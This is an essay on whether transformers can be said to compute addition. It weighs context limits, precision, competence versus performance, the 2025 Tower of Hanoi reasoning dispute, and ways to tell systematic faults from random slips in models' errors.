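Real transformers have finite context windows, so they can receive only finitely many inputs. A transformer with 12 symbols (ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign) and a window of 100 tokens has about 10¹⁰⁸ possible inputs. In principle, a table could list the answer to each one. Taken literally, the claim that this transformer adds numbers of every length is false, because most numbers don't fit in the window.

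Showing that some transformer exists for each length is also not enough to show that one transformer works at every length, because each length limit may need a different one. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that one can construct a transformer that copies any string up to a given length, even though trained transformers are unlikely to extend copying to longer strings.

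A better reading is that one set of weights would remain correct if someone extended the window. This reading makes sense because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Zhou and colleagues observe that without a position encoding, a fixed set of weights already defines a function on inputs of any length. A rotary encoding also has a rule for later positions. But a network that has learned a separate label for each of 512 positions has no label for position 513, so its behavior there depends on the label someone adds. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with a much larger brain would answer. An engineer, however, can specify exactly how to extend a network.

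The extension also has to specify the numerical precision. A network that stores a count in 8 bits can distinguish only 256 values, however long its window is. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites proofs that transformers with infinite precision can carry out any computation, but shows that what transformers can express depends on their precision. Many theorists let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about 10 bits to number a thousand positions and 20 to number a million.

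The precision of the arithmetic can change whether the claim is true. The 36-parameter network from the addition contest weights digits by powers of ten. To get the longest carries right, such a network has to keep roughly as many significant digits as the numbers have, and standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16. With a longer window but the same arithmetic, the network would probably fail on some thirty-digit sums, although the same weights might give the right totals if the arithmetic were exact.

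## When failure on longer inputs counts against the ascribed function

A small context window or coarse arithmetic can excuse some wrong totals for long numbers. But trained transformers often fail on numbers only a little longer than those in their training data, and these numbers fit easily in the window. Such failures suggest an argument that the networks never computed addition:

1. A system computes a function only if, performance limits aside, it gives the right output throughout the function's domain.
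2. Trained transformers give wrong outputs for longer inputs that fit in their context windows.
3. Performance limits don't explain these failures.
4. So these transformers don't compute the function.

A performance limit is a shortage of memory, time, precision or attention that stops a system from producing the results its procedure would otherwise give. The domain of addition is all pairs of whole numbers.

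Wei goes further in the 2026 paper on the dynamics of generalization, which introduced the automaton that adds million-digit numbers. Wei writes that for a rule without exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule at all. A model that sometimes got 2 + 2 wrong would be "completely failing to understand addition". Wei contrasts such models with children, who grasp within a few years of learning to count that every number has a next one. The paper's experiments tested only the automaton, so its evidence that transformers fail comes from other people's work.

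This standard is too strict because it makes no allowance for performance limits. A child who understands addition may never say that 2 + 2 is 5, but she will make mistakes in a page of twenty-digit sums. Wei also calls the human brain the only known system that generalizes perfectly to any length. People make mistakes, so that can be true only of the results their procedure would give if they followed it without error.

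### How far "can add" reaches

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the total of 99,999,999 and 1. It shows an error sign, but people still say that it adds. They could defend this by saying that the short display is a performance limit, since the same circuit design with more digits would give the right total. Or they could say that they only ever meant numbers that fit on the display.

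The appeal to performance limits is more natural with a person. If a bookkeeper occasionally writes a wrong digit, she will get some long sums wrong, but we would still say she can add, because her method gives the right total at any length when she follows it. She can also go back over the columns and find her mistake. The two-column adder can't do this, and however many columns its makers give it, it will still miss carries that start too far away.

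The other defence limits the claim to a stated length. If someone claims only that a network adds numbers of up to forty digits, its failures at sixty digits don't count against the claim. Users often need only this limited ability. It also makes the argument's conclusion less dramatic, since a network that fails to compute addition over all whole numbers can still add over a useful range.

But the range of inputs has to be fixed independently of the errors. Any system that gets some sums right, including one that computes quus, computes addition over those sums. The length of the longest numbers in a network's training data is a less arbitrary limit. A claim restricted to inputs within a limit gives no reason to expect correct answers beyond it, and wrong totals within it still need an explanation.

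### What competence includes

The standard distinction between an ability and its exercise comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated competence, what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, what she does with it on a particular occasion. The sentence "The vase the girl the teacher praised dropped broke" follows the rules of English and means that the teacher praised the girl, the girl dropped the vase, and the vase broke. Most readers lose track of it, but Chomsky's followers attribute this to the limits of the reader's memory, not to a gap in her knowledge of grammar.

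*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that some linguists treat performance errors as mostly irrelevant to competence, but many cognitive scientists doubt that performance and competence are so completely separate. If memory limits affect which rules people learn, we can't uncover a perfect grammar just by discounting those limits.

*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, explains why it is a mistake to equate competence with Marr's computational level, as people sometimes do. On the post's reading, the computational level specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, as in "an adding machine performs addition". A theory of competence also gives rules for producing the outputs, while ignoring memory size, processing time, distraction and tiredness.

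This matters for the immunity thesis because anyone who defends "this network can add" by blaming its wrong totals on performance limits is making a claim about the network's procedure, which a mechanistic finding could refute. To set aside the bookkeeper's tiredness, we have to know what she would have written if she had been alert. We can't work that out from the definition of addition, because it depends on the method she uses. If she had been using the two-column method, rest wouldn't have helped. The blog post adds that a theory of competence may describe idealised rules without much concern for whether the system follows them, but such a theory can't be used to excuse a wrong answer.

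The defence is reasonable in some cases. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that failure doesn't show a model lacks a capacity if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists prompt format, tokenization, context length and output constraints among the possible explanations. Its example is a false-belief test, which asks what someone will do when they don't know that the facts have changed. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

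Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models usually apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance only to discount successes. Using it to excuse failures is also fair, but a defender who may blame any wrong answer on some unspecified limit has made the capability claim impossible to refute. There has to be a way to check whether the limit caused the error.

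### Adding badly or doing something else well

Suppose the bookkeeper is distracted while adding 5555 and 4445, forgets a carry, and writes 9000. The two-column adder also gives 9000. The bookkeeper's answer is a miscomputation, a wrong output from a system that is still computing the function in question, because she departed from her method, which gives 10,000. The two-column adder has correctly computed a different function, which agrees with addition except when a carry starts too far to the right.

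We can often tell these cases apart by asking again. The bookkeeper will probably get the sum right the second time, while the adder will repeat its answer. This works less well for a neural network, which at its most predictable setting gives the same answer every time, whatever the reason for it. In a strict sense, every network correctly computes the function that its weights determine. To call one of its outputs a miscomputation, we need to describe the network as approximately following some procedure and identify what made it depart from that procedure in that case.

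Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a mathematical description of this kind. They imagine an ideal transformer whose weights solve a task perfectly, and suppose the real model acts like a copy with slightly different weights. When the copy should attend to only two digits and a carry, it also picks up a little from irrelevant digits. These small errors accumulate over a long text, and once they cross a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. If this is right, the model is adding and sometimes miscomputes. But they assume such an ideal version exists for the model's procedure. They infer it from the pattern of correct and incorrect answers, without examining the model's internals.

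### Relieving a limit without retraining

We can check directly whether a limit caused an error by relieving the limit and changing nothing else. If the bookkeeper makes mistakes in mental arithmetic, we can give her a pencil. If the mistakes stop, her limited memory probably caused them. More memory or time would not help the two-column adder.

When we relieve a limit on a network, its learned weights must stay the same, because retraining may teach it a procedure it lacked. In that case, its later success doesn't excuse its earlier failure. The relief also mustn't do the work being tested. A bookkeeper being tested on addition can use a pencil, which relieves her memory, but not a calculator, which would do the adding for her.

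Few experiments on position encoding meet the first condition. Shintani compared ways of labelling the digits' positions by training a new network for each. This shows what such networks can learn, but not whether the original network could already have added if it had been able to find the digits. To test that, one could keep the original weights and give the digits of 049 + 007 the position labels they would have had in 49 + 07, while hiding the extra zeros. If accuracy rose from nearly zero back to 92%, the unfamiliar layout would have been the obstacle.

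New labels would not be enough for real three-digit sums. The network uses the hundreds digit as a sign of a carry, and that fault in its procedure would remain even if it could find the digits easily.

Raju and Netrapalli relieved a similar difficulty without retraining the model. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to multiply 7,869 by numbers of various lengths. In one version, the prompt told it to turn each number into a polynomial first, so that 4,817 would become 4x³ + 8x² + x + 7. The powers of x mark each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash did better than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Part of Flash's trouble was therefore probably keeping track of the digits. But the prompt also prescribed a method of multiplying, which may explain some of the improvement.

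A chain of thought relieves another limit, the number of steps a network can take before it has to answer. If a model gets long sums wrong when it answers at once but right when it writes out its working, a shortage of steps is a good explanation for its errors. Asking only for the working is safer than spelling out the column method, which may supply what the model lacked. Even if the model succeeds when asked only for its working, this supports only the claim that it can add when it writes out the steps.

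This kind of relief would do little to fix some failures. The parity models that Anil and colleagues trained with a scratchpad often got even the first few steps wrong, so they had not simply run out of steps. Their model for 30-bit strings failed when only the number of ones changed, so neither length nor output space can explain its errors. Step 3 of the argument looks sound for that model.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

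In the summer of 2025, researchers argued publicly about whether an output limit could excuse a failure on longer problems. The argument began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

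To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although their token limits allowed much more. Putting a suitable algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

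Critics replied that the test had measured how much the models could or would write. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of the twelve-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of the thirteen-disk one. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the fifteen-disk solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

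Lawsen later said that his reply, much of it written by Claude Opus, was a joke full of errors, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The arithmetic about thirteen disks is still correct, but it doesn't explain a collapse at eight, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this in his paper and suggests that the models chose to stop early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answers were cut off when models had 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks.

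Lawrence Chan made a more careful criticism in his post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, for which he repeated part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, state the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong list of moves without working through the algorithm. Chan added that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead.

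Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version that left out puzzles with more than twelve disks. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random token sampling, and its performance still collapsed. They didn't want programs as answers because they were testing whether a model could carry out the steps, much as a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand doesn't want answers from software.

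Random slips at a constant rate can't explain the early mistakes. If such slips had spoiled half the model's attempts by move 40, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 58% of the time. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, so its errors must have become more frequent in larger puzzles. But this doesn't show that the model lacked the procedure. It may have stopped working carefully, as Chan saw it do with nine disks, or its attention may have become less precise as the text grew. Switching off the random choice of tokens wouldn't prevent either.

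Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, eased these limits without retraining the model. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program put both into the next request. For each step, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The system solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

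Voting helps a great deal if mistakes are rare and independent. Suppose that the model gets one step in a thousand wrong. Without voting, it would have almost no chance of completing a million steps. If the right answer has to beat a single wrong one by three votes, the chance of choosing the wrong one at any step is about

(0.001/0.999)³ ≈ 1 in a billion

so the system would get through all the steps about 99.9% of the time. Voting can't correct a systematic fault. Three votes from the two-column adder would give 9000 three times.

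In their preliminary tests, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that the trouble in the Apple experiment came from having to keep track of a long solution, and that applying the rule for each move was not much harder in larger puzzles. But Meyerson's models were different and relied on a surrounding program to store the position and count the votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy, although Shojaee and colleagues had found that supplying a strategy alone made no difference.

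The dispute therefore mixes several capability claims. The Apple results are good evidence that those models couldn't reliably write out the full eight-disk solution in one answer, but weak evidence that they couldn't apply the rule for a single move or state the algorithm. Other tests suggest that language models of that period could do both.

### Two adders with the same accuracy

Very different faults can produce the same decline in accuracy as inputs get longer, so that decline alone is not enough to identify the cause of failure.

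Suppose one adder uses the school method but writes a wrong digit at random in 0.1% of columns. It will get about 90% of hundred-digit sums right (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 37% of thousand-digit sums. A second adder writes a wrong digit whenever a 7 stands above an 8 and the column to the right sums to 9, and only then. With random digits, a 7 stands above an 8 in one column out of a hundred, and the column to the right sums to 9 one time in ten, so this fault also affects about 0.1% of columns.

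| Test | Adder with random slips | Adder with the 7-and-8 fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random hundred-digit sums | 90% right | 91% right |
| Random thousand-digit sums | 37% right | 37% right |
| Hundred-digit sums chosen to contain the pattern | 90% right | 0% right |
| Hundred-digit sums chosen to avoid the pattern | 90% right | 100% right |

A few sums chosen using knowledge of the mechanism immediately distinguish the two adders, but their curves would not differ usefully however many random tests we ran.

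A sudden collapse isn't decisive either. Raju and Netrapalli found that independent slips fit their data badly, and proposed a steeper curve. In their account, the typical size of the accumulated error grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the error can push the answer in two main directions, their formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here c is the length and r measures the noise. When r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. The model uses the same procedure at every length, but a tester who saw only these figures might think it had a procedure for short inputs and none for long ones.

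The formula fitted most of the results from three models on eight tasks, including a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt gave a simple rule for every move. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that small errors accumulate, not that the models' reasoning collapses. The fit makes their explanation plausible, but the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and a systematic fault could produce a similar curve.

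When Gemini 2.5 Pro added numbers in its own way, its accuracy rose and fell so erratically with length that Raju and Netrapalli's formula didn't fit at all. The formula did fit when the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been choosing different algorithms for different lengths. If so, correct answers at one length would be poor evidence about its performance at another, and its mistakes couldn't be excused as slips in carrying out a single procedure.

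### Errors where the mechanism predicts them

To tell a systematic fault from random slips, researchers can check whether the errors cluster on the inputs that a proposed mechanism would get wrong. Quirke and Barez, for example, correctly predicted that their network would struggle with long carries. The mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found in hundred-digit sums didn't cluster on carries, though they may follow another pattern that nobody has looked for.

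The form of a wrong answer can also be evidence. If Shintani's network uses the hundreds digit as a sign of a carry, it should prefer 0 or 1 there even when the sum needs another digit. In all three groups of test sums, its internal scores were higher for the digit that would mark the carry than for the correct digit. More training on familiar examples left this preference in place, while training on examples aimed at the fault reversed it.

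Mostly random errors can still cluster somewhat. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 Tower of Hanoi steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. Over the full million steps, however, a few were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers, the model's first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if the errors were independent.

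Clustered errors alone don't show that a system computes a different function, because performance limits also affect some inputs more than others. People adding in their heads make more mistakes when there are many carries to remember. GPT-4's letter-counting errors, which Ku and colleagues trace to its training on text prediction, also clustered on less common numbers.

Easing the limit helps to separate these cases. People who fail at long carries in their heads can do them with a pencil. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network would still get 555 + 446 wrong with a longer context window or more precise arithmetic, because for each middle digit it checks too few columns to the right. Its errors occur on the sums where its procedure should fail, and neither change would fix them, so they count against the claim that it adds five-digit numbers.
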